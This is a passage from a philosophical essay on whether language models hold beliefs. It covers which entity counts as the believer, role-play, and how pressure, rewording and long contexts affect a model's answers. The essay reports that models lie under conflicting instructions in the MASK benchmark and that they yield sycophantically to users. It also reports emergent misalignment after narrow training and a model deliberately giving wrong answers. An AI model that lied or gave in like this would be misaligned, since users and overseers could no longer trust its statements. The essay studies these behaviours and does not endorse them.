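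The researchers also did not change a model's belief and show that its decisions changed as a result, as Woodward's account of explanation requires. The experiment on instances comes closest. Random sampling determined the reasoning, and the reports and decisions that followed were correlated. However, the reasoning stayed in the context while the model decided. If the reasoning included a remark that screening is cheap and harmless, that remark could have affected the decision without changing how likely the model thought the disease was.

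A sceptic can also imagine a simpler machine, such as a hospital calculator that computes a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, then answers all 16 questions by comparing the score with a threshold. That one number would predict its answers almost perfectly, yet few people would say the calculator believes the patient is ill. The interpretationist can reply that the calculator cannot answer questions about werewolves, whereas one model handled all three subjects. The difference is then one of range, as it was for the thermostat.

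In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the next one. Its behaviour would be as predictable from attributed beliefs as a person's, so requiring those beliefs to predict a wide range of behaviour does not exclude it. Dennett replied that there are so many possible conversations that nobody could build the machine, and that anything that behaved this way in practice would need a more interesting way to produce its replies. He is probably right, but he thereby concedes that good predictions are partly evidence of what produces the behaviour. A language model certainly isn't a simple list of replies, though this alone does not show that the process behind its answers is belief.

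Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models believe anything. Such a sceptic and an interpretationist would expect the same answers from the model, so asking it more questions would not settle their dispute. The sceptic needs some other requirement for belief, such as conscious experience or a particular kind of internal state, and a reason to think the model does not meet it.

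## Whether the believer is the model, the conversation or the character

Smolin and Wilder inferred one degree of belief from answers in sixteen separate conversations, so they treated all sixteen as coming from a single believer. Whether an answer is an exception depends on this choice of believer. For example, someone who says that the Browns think dinner is at seven has to explain why Mrs Brown says eight, unless they attribute a different belief to each of the Browns.

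Language models raise this problem constantly, because one set of weights serves thousands of conversations. Suppose a user pastes in a convincing report that the Eiffel Tower has closed for repairs, and the model tells her it is closed. In another conversation, it tells someone else the tower is open. Whichever belief we attribute to the model as a whole, one of these answers is an exception to the sincere-answer generalisation. If we instead attribute a belief to the instance in each conversation, neither answer is an exception.

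### Quasi-beliefs and threads

The philosopher David Chalmers discusses what the believer could be in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He introduces the term "quasi-belief" to avoid first settling whether models have real beliefs. A system quasi-believes p if an appropriate scheme of interpretation would treat its behaviour as that of something that believes p. An interpretationist would call this belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. He admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", in a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Predictions based on quasi-beliefs are still hedged, since Chalmers says that a model which quasi-believes a solution is the most helpful one, and quasi-desires to be helpful, will give that solution "other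 things being equal".

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list his five requirements for whatever has the quasi-beliefs. It should actually process the inputs and produce the outputs, persist through a conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and be a single unified system. Persistence makes coherence harder, because a believer that lasts longer has more chances to contradict itself.

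Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate for the believer because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular computer is no better, since it may serve many conversations at once, and a company may process successive steps of one conversation in New York, Texas and California. A more promising candidate is the instance of the model that runs on one conversation, wherever the hardware is. We follow this instance as its context grows.

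Some services switch models during a conversation, for example to give a hard question to a slower model. For this reason, Chalmers's preferred candidate is the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the record of the conversation from the one before.

Beckmann and Butlin think the believer changes when the model does. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that it draws on when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token can draw on the first hundred through 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it wrote one ending in "rabbit", and a representation of that word was active before the line began. A second model that took over halfway through would have only the text. It would build its own representations and might end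 the line with "habit" instead.

If one model says the tower is in Paris and its replacement says Rome, someone who thinks the believer is the thread has to explain the conflict as an exception, whereas Beckmann and Butlin can attribute the answers to two different believers. Beckmann and Butlin's argument depends on what happens inside the models, so an interpretationist may not accept it. Congdon imagines alternating between two models at every token and expects the text to remain coherent, although he has not tried it. If he is right, an interpreter could predict the conversation well by attributing one set of beliefs to the thread, while Beckmann and Butlin would have to say that the believer changed with every token or that there was no believer.

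### Personas

A model can also change character during a conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in the first stage of its training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think a user is talking to something roughly like a character in a story that the model generates.

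Beckmann and Butlin reserve "persona" for a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise across conversations and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. Much of their evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour more widely. For example, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When they asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the training activated dispositions the model already had, because it did not cover questions of this kind.

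They also ran their own small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that gradually leads the model to present itself as a conscious being, which they call Aura. They changed only the numbers the model had stored for its own earlier replies, moving them towards those typical of the Assistant, and left the text and the weights as they were. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. Without the edit, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and with the edit it always called itself a "language model". On twelve other questions, the edit lowered the average score for Aura-like answers from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

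This is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it suggests that the weights and the text are not enough to predict the answer if someone has altered the stored numbers. But it involved only one model and one conversation, and it does not show that Aura and the Assistant are separate believers. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, and we still regard him as one person. Beckmann and Butlin add that the new persona, like Gage, keeps its access to what came before. They still take seriously the view that a change of persona is a change of mind, because that view assigns beliefs to something with coherent values.

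If a persona is the believer, we still have to decide whether it is the same believer in every conversation. Someone who loses her account and gets the same model to produce Aura again may feel that she has found an old friend. But suppose two users tell two Auras conflicting things about a recent event, and each Aura accepts what it hears. If both are the same Aura, then it believes both p and not-p. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences.

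That is a reasonable answer, but it means that anyone attributing one of these beliefs has to say which conversation they mean, just as we have to say when a person held a belief. So for beliefs that come from the conversation, attributing them to the persona supports no wider predictions than attributing them to the instance. It does support wider predictions for beliefs that come from training, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but Aura and the Assistant probably share those anyway.

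### An actor's line or another believer

Role-play is the hardest case. Suppose a user asks a model to be Charles Darwin in 1882, and it says that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists no longer believe in. This could be like an actor's line, which gives us an excuse for the false answer because the model, or the Assistant, knows there is no aether. Or it could be the sincere answer of another believer, the Darwin character, and need no excuse. (A sceptic would say that nothing here believes anything.)

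*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes two people, Roberta and Callum, who play a ruthless queen and a bard in Dungeons and Dragons. Attributing beliefs to the queen helps to predict what she will say. But the game is explained more simply if only the players have minds than if their characters have minds too, so the queen has no mind. Keeling and Street think the characters in conversations with language models are different. They argue that these characters emerge from the user and the model predicting each other, and that attributing beliefs to them is essential for predicting the conversation efficiently.

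To decide between the readings, we need situations in which they predict different things.

| Situation | If it is an actor's line | If the Darwin character believes it |
|---|---|---|
| The user ends the game and asks for an honest answer | The model denies that there is an aether | The character still affirms it, or another believer has taken over |
| The user expresses doubt during the game | The model may give up Darwin's false claims more easily than his true ones | The character defends both about equally |
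| A later question depends on the claim | The model may use modern physics | The character reasons from the aether |

The first test is weaker than it looks, because if the model denies the aether once the game is over, a defender of the second reading can say that the answer comes from the Assistant and not from Darwin. The other tests avoid this problem because the character is still speaking, but a perfect actor would pass them all while only acting. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, treat this as a general problem, because the better a model is at playing a part, the less its behaviour differs from that of the character. They report Chalmers's response that a model that never drops a character "realizes" it rather than merely playing it, though nobody has said how persistent a character must be to count as realized.

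*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports tests of the second and third kinds on Llama 3.3 70B. The tests used fifteen historical characters, each with 120 false statements that the character would probably have accepted. The researchers made the model assert one of these statements, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the statement.

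After light training on 300 answers in character, the model defended the false statements only 14 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 35 per cent of the time. It defended 65 per cent of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so it was not simply giving in whenever it was challenged. Darwin would have no reason to treat the two groups of statements differently, but a model that has learned modern science would. The model often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character. These results support the first reading. Characters created by a prompt alone defended their false beliefs even less.

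This also weakens Congdon's objection that quasi-beliefs are of little use if telling a model to act as a villain instantly inverts them. The prompt changes what the model asserts. But if the model abandons the assertion under mild pressure and does not reason from it, an interpreter who considers more than the first answer has little reason to say the quasi-belief has changed.

Deeper training gave a different result. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a description of each character's outlook and trained the model on it in several stages. The model then defended the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 70 per cent of the time. It also denied modern truths much more often than the original model. The second reading is more plausible here. However, this training changes the weights, so even someone who thinks the model is the believer can say there is now a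 new believer.

In other cases both sides can claim the same evidence. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. Each time the model switched sides, an internal pattern that had separated factual from non-factual answers on this subject reversed. Beckmann and Butlin cite the study as evidence that what a model represents as true depends on its persona. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing two roles and that its beliefs had not fundamentally changed.

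Another result makes a single believer the simpler explanation. After a different conversation about consciousness, the model's accuracy on basic science questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. If the two sides of such an argument are separate believers, they probably agree about nearly everything except the point in dispute, as Roberta and her queen agree that fire is hot.

The Assistant may also be a role. In a debate described in the blog post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Chalmers said that Claude realises the Assistant rather than playing it. Jack Lindsey asked why the same would not be true of John F. Kennedy when a model writes Kennedy's lines in a transcript. The post's answer is that the two differ once the model has to act. A simulated Kennedy can't sign a cheque or telephone his wife, and will soon find that the world does not treat him as president. An AI that takes itself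 to be an AI assistant finds the users and programming tools it expects. This gives us a reason to expect the Assistant's beliefs about itself to hold up when it acts, but it applies less to Darwin's aether, which a conversation may never test.

### What a narrower believer costs

We can remove any exception by attributing the answer to a different believer, but each new believer makes earlier answers less useful for prediction. Suppose an investigator asks whether p is true five times in each of 200 conversations. In 120 of them, the model always says yes. The other 80 begin with an instruction to play a certain character, and in those it always says no. The first answer the investigator hears is yes. She attributes a belief to each believer from its first answer, then predicts the rest of its answers.

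| Who she thinks the believer is | Answers she has to hear first | Answers she can predict | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 999 | 599 |
| The persona (Assistant or character) | 2 | 998 | 998 |
| The instance | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Whatever gave that one answer | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Personas do best here because the opening instruction shows which one is active. Someone who could identify the persona only by whether it affirmed p would have to hear an answer in every conversation, and would do no better than with instances.

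Instead of attributing separate beliefs to personas, the investigator could attribute one belief to the model and treat the instruction to play a character as an excuse for answers that do not fit it. "The model believes p, but denies it when playing this character" predicts the same answers as "the Assistant believes p and the character does not". She can therefore account for the exception either by hedging the generalisation or by choosing a different believer. To choose between the two descriptions, she has to look at other behaviour, such as whether the character defends its claims and reasons from them.

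The best choice also depends on what the person attributing the belief needs to predict. A user halfway through a conversation can rely on what this instance has said so far. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to predict what it will say in future conversations, and she can't do that from beliefs that belong only to past instances.

Congdon comes close to the last row of the table when he proposes that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens, though he means this as a point about computation. A believer that lasted for only one answer could never contradict itself. If the model said "Paris" and then "Rome", we could attribute each answer to a different believer. The sincere-answer generalisation would then have no exceptions, but it would not help us predict what the model will say next.

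## When a language model's answer shows what it believes

People who use language models mostly infer beliefs from answers rather than the reverse. If they ask where the Eiffel Tower is and the model answers "Paris", they conclude that it believes the tower is in Paris. This follows the simple form of Kripke's principle, by which we infer belief from sincere assent. This inference also has exceptions. For example, an earlier message may have told the model to answer every question with the name of a capital city.

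### What can defeat the inference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the philosopher John Pollock with distinguishing two kinds of defeaters, which are facts that overturn a defeasible inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater removes the evidence's support for the conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

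Pollock, in a paper also called *Defeasible Reasoning*, illustrates both with swans. Someone who has seen many white swans infers that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not, which rebuts her conclusion. Then Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. This gives her no reason to think Herbert is wrong about swans, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. But she can no longer rely on his claim, so her original conclusion is reasonable again.

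Suppose a model answers that the tower is in Rome. If it then books a train to Paris for a visitor who wants to see the tower, the booking rebuts the conclusion that it believes its answer. If an earlier message contained an instruction to answer "Rome" to every question, that instruction undercuts the conclusion, because the model would have answered "Rome" whatever it believed.

Unfavourable conditions are undercutting defeaters. Showing that "Rome" came from such a message removes a reason to think that the model believes the tower is in Rome, but gives no reason to think that it believes the tower is in Paris. An investigator who explains away every wrong answer may therefore end up with no evidence for or against her attribution.

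Pollock also discusses conflicts that nothing resolves. In his example, Jones says it is raining, Smith says it isn't, and we trust them equally. Pollock thinks we should form no belief about whether it is raining. Likewise, if a model answers a question with "Paris" in half of its ordinary conversations and "Rome" in the other half, and nothing undercuts either answer, we should attribute neither belief to it.

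### A default in favour of attributing beliefs

All this assumes that a model's answer is some reason to attribute a belief. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that it is. Their rule is to ascribe mentality unless something defeats the ascription. They draw on a thought experiment in which we exchange letters with a pen pal for a lifetime. We would not need to meet him to conclude that he had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion merely because he turned out to be a machine.

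Sceptics propose two types of defeater, one of which concerns robustness. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor begins to suspect that she memorised the answers or cheated. A model that solves a puzzle and then fails a slight variation of it invites the same suspicion, so the failure undercuts the evidence from the earlier success.

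Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system can have an ability and fail to show it. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters. The failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make odd mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although it was Noah's Ark. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and a surgeon then says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models gave it even when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died.

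The reply about "strawberry" is the stronger of the two. Anyone can check how a model divides words into tokens, and the explanation predicts trouble with spelling but not with questions about fruit. The comparison with Moses shows only that such errors are compatible with having beliefs. Without naming a cause, someone could use the distinction between having an ability and showing it to defend any attribution of belief, whatever the model got wrong.

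A sceptic who says that a model has merely memorised similar questions needs to say how different a question must be before it counts as new. Whether a question is new is also hard to check, because companies rarely disclose their training data. The sceptic also has to decide which features of human belief are essential, and Schwitzgebel and the representationalists disagree about that.

The other type of defeater concerns origins. A sceptic may say that training to predict the next token fully explains a model's answers, so beliefs are superfluous. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this objection succeeds only if the two explanations compete and the sceptic's is better. Neurons explain what people do without making their beliefs superfluous. And "it predicts the next token" fits every possible answer, so it gives no reason to expect one answer over another, whereas attributing a belief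 does give such a reason.

Some sceptics claim that a model's history rules out mental states, for instance because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may well learn to represent what people think and want while learning to predict their words or please human raters, so the sceptics would have to show that this doesn't happen.

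They do accept that the origin of a model's answers in training text could defeat one inference, from a model's describing experiences to its having them. Training text is full of people describing their experiences, which plausibly explains why a model can describe experiences without having any. A person can likewise learn from books how to describe pain without being in pain. Training text also places the Eiffel Tower in Paris many times, but this does less to undermine the inference that a model believes the tower is there, because a person who learns the tower's location from books does have a belief about it.

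They conclude only that we may attribute beliefs in an undemanding sense, such as one based on Fodor's three marks of propositional attitudes. This default supports attributing some beliefs to a model. To find out which, we have to know when its answers are good evidence, and five conditions might make them unreliable. For each condition, it matters whether the failures stay within a limited range, as Schwitzgebel suggests, and whether anything besides the failures shows that the condition is present.

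### Leading questions and rewordings

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports an experiment that tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, using several ways of introducing a falsehood about each. When a leading question stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model made one error in 25. It was much more likely to accept the falsehood when the prompt took it for granted while asking about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The two framings gave different results for 19 facts, and for 18 of these the model erred only when the prompt took the falsehood for granted.

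A model asked for the population of "London, the capital of France" may give London's population because it overlooked the false description. This is a good excuse, since such errors mostly disappear when the question draws attention to the falsehood. People make the same mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. In any case, the model's answer is poor evidence of what it believes about the capital of France, because it was asked only for London's population.

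*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree, but found that they tended to answer yes/no questions with "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, rewording a neutral choice between A and B as a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this bias in newer models by asking whether an action was wrong and also whether it was acceptable:

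bias = P("yes" when asked if it was wrong) + P("yes" when asked if it was acceptable) − 1

A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of a question and its opposite, so its bias is 0. If a model says "yes" to the question 50 per cent of the time and to its opposite 30 per cent of the time, its bias is −20 percentage points. On moral questions, the bias was at most 6.6 points in either direction when nobody was arguing with the model, but disagreement from the user shifted it towards "no", by as much as 26.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Asking the opposite question provides independent evidence, because a model that answers "no" to both has not revealed a view about the action. Averaging the rate of "yes" to the question with the rate of "no" to its opposite removes the bias, provided it affects both equally.

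Inconsistency across ordinary rewordings is harder to excuse. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the same model gave at least two different answers to 15 to 30 per cent of benchmark questions when researchers paraphrased them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that they often switched between right and wrong answers when questions were paraphrased, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23 per cent. Because the models often answered at least one paraphrase correctly, the paper suggests that they have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently.

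One correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. A model guessing independently among four options has a 76 per cent chance of being right at least once in five attempts. Letting models paraphrase the question improved their performance, which is better evidence because lucky guesses would not explain the improvement. But calling the failure "inconsistent retrieval" does not identify its cause. Unless someone can predict which wordings will fail, it is safer to attribute no settled belief on questions that the model answers inconsistently. Most questions received one consistent answer, so many beliefs can still be attributed.

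### Pressure from the user

Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 trials on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each trial, the model saw a question, an answer already given (usually its own), and one line from the user, then answered again. Control trials left out only the user's line. The effect of pressure from the user is the difference in how often the model changed its answer with and without that line.

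Each model first answered the same 240 moral questions 21 times. A user's fairly confident statement of the opposite view then had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers had been divided than on questions where all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten questions it was most divided about and 17.5 points on those it had always answered the same way. The statement had no effect on Claude Opus 5 in either group of questions.

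Pressure is a poor excuse on the divided questions, because the model showed no settled view on them even without it. It is a better excuse on the other questions. For example, Sonnet 5 said 21 times out of 21 that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, but said it was wrong after a single line of disagreement. The control shows that the line caused the change, but not whether the model gave in or changed its mind.

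How far a model moves also depends on the kind of pressure. GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points when the user stated an opposing opinion, but only 4.7 when the user mildly disputed its answer without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved more under the mild dispute (21.7 points) than under the opposing opinion (13.1). So "it gives in under pressure" is too vague to predict much about a model unless we specify what the user does.

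Huang and Zhang then asked six of the models whether a counter would pass a certain value after a number of steps. When a user disagreed, Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. Under most of the polite challenges, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15 per cent to between 70 and 91 per cent, and about nine in ten of those replies reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user offered an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. For Sonnet 4.6, then, the original question was the unfavourable condition, and the answer under pressure was often better evidence of what the model would conclude on reflection.

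*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model drops a right answer although the user has provided no new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer on good evidence. The user gave Sonnet 4.6 no evidence, so its corrections fit neither definition. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), an uninformative challenge can be useful feedback if the model has room to reason before it answers. An investigator who requires one-word replies to keep her test simple may therefore cause the failure that she later excuses.

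A language model can repeat an answer reliably and still replace it when someone suggests another, so stability under repeated questioning is a weak test of belief. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, still got wrong when asked again. Asking repeatedly corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the phrasing, but supplying a plausible wrong answer also made models abandon many right ones.

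A new conversation can also make it seem that a model kept a belief it had abandoned. Suppose a user argues a model into saying "Rome", and a fresh conversation produces "Paris". The fresh conversation is a different instance that was never pressured, so it would say "Paris" even if the first instance had changed its mind completely. To find out about the first instance, an investigator has to stay in the same conversation, withdraw the pressure and see what the model says or does next.

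### Conflicting instructions

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 scenarios in which an instruction or a goal conflicts with telling the truth, such as a request for a press statement that would be more effective with a false figure. They also asked each model about the same fact neutrally, and counted a lie when the two answers conflicted. Among ten leading models of the time, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2.

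Instructions make good excuses because anyone can read them and because the model answers differently without them. Ren and colleagues also questioned GPT-4o later in the same conversation, after it had responded to the pressure. They sent a message intended to remove the pressure, for example by telling the model to step out of its role, and asked whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with their classification in 83.6 per cent of the cases they had marked as clearly honest or dishonest.

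In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that models take these situations seriously. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. When the President asked about a security breach, the model included descriptions of its own posture and voice in its reply, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues also asked several models how plausible such prompts were in real use, and most rated them much less plausible than prompts from actual users. This makes it harder to call the reply a lie. It matters less for attributing beliefs, because the reply is poor evidence of what the model believes whether the model is lying or writing fiction.

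Sometimes a model's reply reveals a conflict between answering correctly and another goal. When a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help build a weapon, and told it to reply with a single letter, the model often gave a wrong letter. It then explained, against the instruction, that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. This explanation is independent evidence that the letter did not show what the model believed.

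### Long contexts

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had the models do something that filled their context, and then asked again. Some models debated moral and safety questions with another model for ten rounds. Others read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a political topic on the web. The researchers also gave models tasks in which the choice of action implied a view. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

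| Activity | Model | Changed its stated view | Changed its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Debate | Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Reading | Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Reading | GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Web research | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 9.9% |

In debates, both the models' statements and their actions changed, and Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its statements. If the models were only being polite to their opponents, their statements should have changed but not their actions. With persuasion instead of debate, stated views shifted early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Because the changes were not limited to statements, calling a long context an interfering factor would only protect the original belief attribution from counterevidence. It is better to say that these instances came to hold different views, or that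 the models had no settled views on these subjects.

It is often reasonable to change one's mind after a debate or a long book, and people expect believers to respond to evidence. The experiment also concerned contested moral and political questions, so it gives little reason to think that a long conversation would change a model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is. Comparing one answer before with one answer after also includes any change that would have happened anyway. Huang and Zhang use a control to subtract that change.

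### Sampling noise

On the longer counting problems, Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in up to 26 per cent of control trials, in which the user expressed no disagreement. Without the control, an investigator would have attributed such changes to the user's disagreement.

Noise is the easiest excuse to test, because an evaluator can run the same prompt again. One "Rome" among a hundred answers of "Paris" is an isolated exception by any standard. But if a quarter of the answers change, the variation is evidence about how firmly the model holds its view. Small samples can hide this variation. A model with a 5 per cent chance of giving the other answer would still give 21 matching answers in a row about one time in three, and Huang and Zhang note that 21 matching answers are compatible with a chance as high as 13 per cent.

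### Fixing favourable conditions in advance

The MASK benchmark specifies its favourable conditions before any model answers. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided this is consistent with its answers to related questions. They ask a neutral question three times. If the proposition can only be true or false, they add two indirect questions about related details. They then use another language model to work out what each reply implies, treating phrases such as "some people say" as no answer. Its results led to the same final classification as human judgement in 86.4 per cent of 150 examples.

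If the neutral answers conflict, or the model says it doesn't know, the investigators record "no belief" and do not count the model as lying. This follows Pollock's advice about Jones and Smith. It also keeps the test from being empty, because the investigators have to withdraw the attribution instead of searching for an excuse. The checks are fairly demanding for true-or-false propositions. If each answer were a coin toss, all five would agree about once in 16 attempts, compared with once in four for the three direct questions alone. Larger models passed the checks more often.

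Including cases where a model has no consistent belief in the total affects how we should read its rate of lying. Suppose a model has no consistent belief in 40 cases out of 100 and lies in half of the other 60. Its rate of lying is 30 per cent. A second model has consistent beliefs in all 100 cases and lies in 40 of them. Its rate is higher, at 40 per cent, but it lies less often when it has a consistent belief, in 40 per cent of such cases compared with 50 per cent for the first model.

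Ren and colleagues also excluded opinions, and any prompt that claimed new evidence for a falsehood, since such a prompt might change the belief they were trying to measure. These restrictions are sensible, but they mean the method works best for plain facts that a model knows well, where people disagree least about what the model believes.

### Measuring confidence

Beliefs come in degrees, and *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) examines three ways to measure a model's confidence. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, ask the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or read off the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no".

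Keeling and Street object to the first on the grounds that sampling makes each reported number partly a matter of chance. Any noisy instrument has this problem, and averaging many reports would reduce it. Counting answers has a deeper problem, because the result depends on settings the user chooses. In the earlier example, "Paris" has a 95 per cent chance of coming next and "Rome" has the rest. Another setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

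| Setting | Share of answers that are "Paris" |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 95% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.7% |
| Temperature 2 | 81% |
| Temperature 1, top-p at 0.9 | 100% |

The weights and the question are the same in every row, so the model's confidence should be the same too. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at temperature 1 without top-p restriction, so that answers appear with the probabilities the model learned in training. But they still see no account of why the frequencies of those answers should reflect the model's confidence.

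Reading the probabilities directly avoids sampling, but they are probabilities of tokens, not propositions. Hofweber and colleagues divide the probability of assent by the total for assent and dissent. Keeling and Street reject this kind of measure because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude. If "yes" has a probability of 70 per cent and "probably" has 12 per cent, there is no obvious way to combine them into one number. The probabilities also change with the wording of the question, and choosing any single wording would be arbitrary.

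Keeling and Street conclude that even if models have degrees of belief, the usual methods may measure them wrongly. Smolin and Wilder's later results weaken this worry for strong models, whose reported probabilities predicted their decisions well. This is evidence that the reports are connected to something that guides what the model does, though it does not identify the mechanism Keeling and Street ask for.

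For small models, the worry remains serious. Tran found that as users kept talking to Qwen2.5-7B, its stated confidence fell even when its accuracy stayed the same, while the probability of the words in its answer often rose. The probability that it would call its own answer true hardly moved, except when a user talked it out of a right answer. Tran concludes that these measures cannot all estimate a single underlying confidence. One of them might still be a good estimate, but an investigator would have to say which before looking at the results.

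### Whether the belief survives the prompt

MASK asks the model a neutral question in one conversation and applies pressure in another, so it assumes that the model believes the same thing in both. Pollock thinks that we constantly assume such stability. For example, someone who compares two clock towers by looking at one and then the other assumes that the first has not changed dramatically in the meantime. The assumption is riskier with language models, because the prompt that applies the pressure may also change the belief.

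Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen without strong evidence or prompts designed to break its restrictions. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After most of the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when asked to stop role-playing and describe itself. Smith and colleagues conclude that "You are Qwen" probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so that its later answers were honest.

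A critic could reply that Gemini treated "You are Qwen" as an order to maintain a claim and "pretend" as a game it was free to end. But it would not be surprising if "You are Qwen" changed Gemini's belief about its identity. A model has far less evidence about its identity than about the Eiffel Tower. Most of that evidence comes from its training and its instructions, and developers often use the instructions to tell it what it is.

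Smith and colleagues say that questioning a model, and rewording the questions several times, is often enough to establish what it believes in a particular context. This method may fail if the model is keeping up a lie, since it will then lie in its further answers too. The investigator then has to rely on the model's answers in other contexts, and must therefore assume that its beliefs are the same there.

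Smith and colleagues point out that training a model on documents that state a chosen falsehood only sometimes makes the model believe it, and that researchers have to check whether it does by the same methods they would use for any other belief. A comparison between two versions of a model, only one of which has learned that p, is therefore only as reliable as those methods.

They also point out that actions reveal beliefs only to someone who knows what the subject wants. It is reasonable to guess that animals want food, safety and mates, but nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything. Nearly all a model does in a conversation is produce text, so there may be no separate action to compare with its words.

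Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to interpret for this reason, but warn that real tasks also allow more explanations for what an agent does. If an agent says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then buys a ticket to Paris, an investigator can weigh the purchase against the statement, provided she knows that the agent's user wants to see the tower.

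## Whether a model's internal states can replace the hedge

Fodor expected a lower-level science to specify exactly when a belief has its usual effects. Neurologists cannot yet test this on people, but investigators have a better chance with language models, because they can record every number a model computes, change some of them and run the same text again. At temperature zero, the weights and the context already provide a complete lower-level description, but only in terms of arithmetic. Investigators have to find the belief among the numbers before they can use this description to specify when the belief leads to an answer.

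### Probes

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises the list in a series of steps called layers. These lists are the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small, separate classifier that estimates, from one of these lists alone, whether the statement that produced it is true. Researchers train the probe on activations from statements they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", then test it on new statements.

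The simplest probes are linear:

Pr(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

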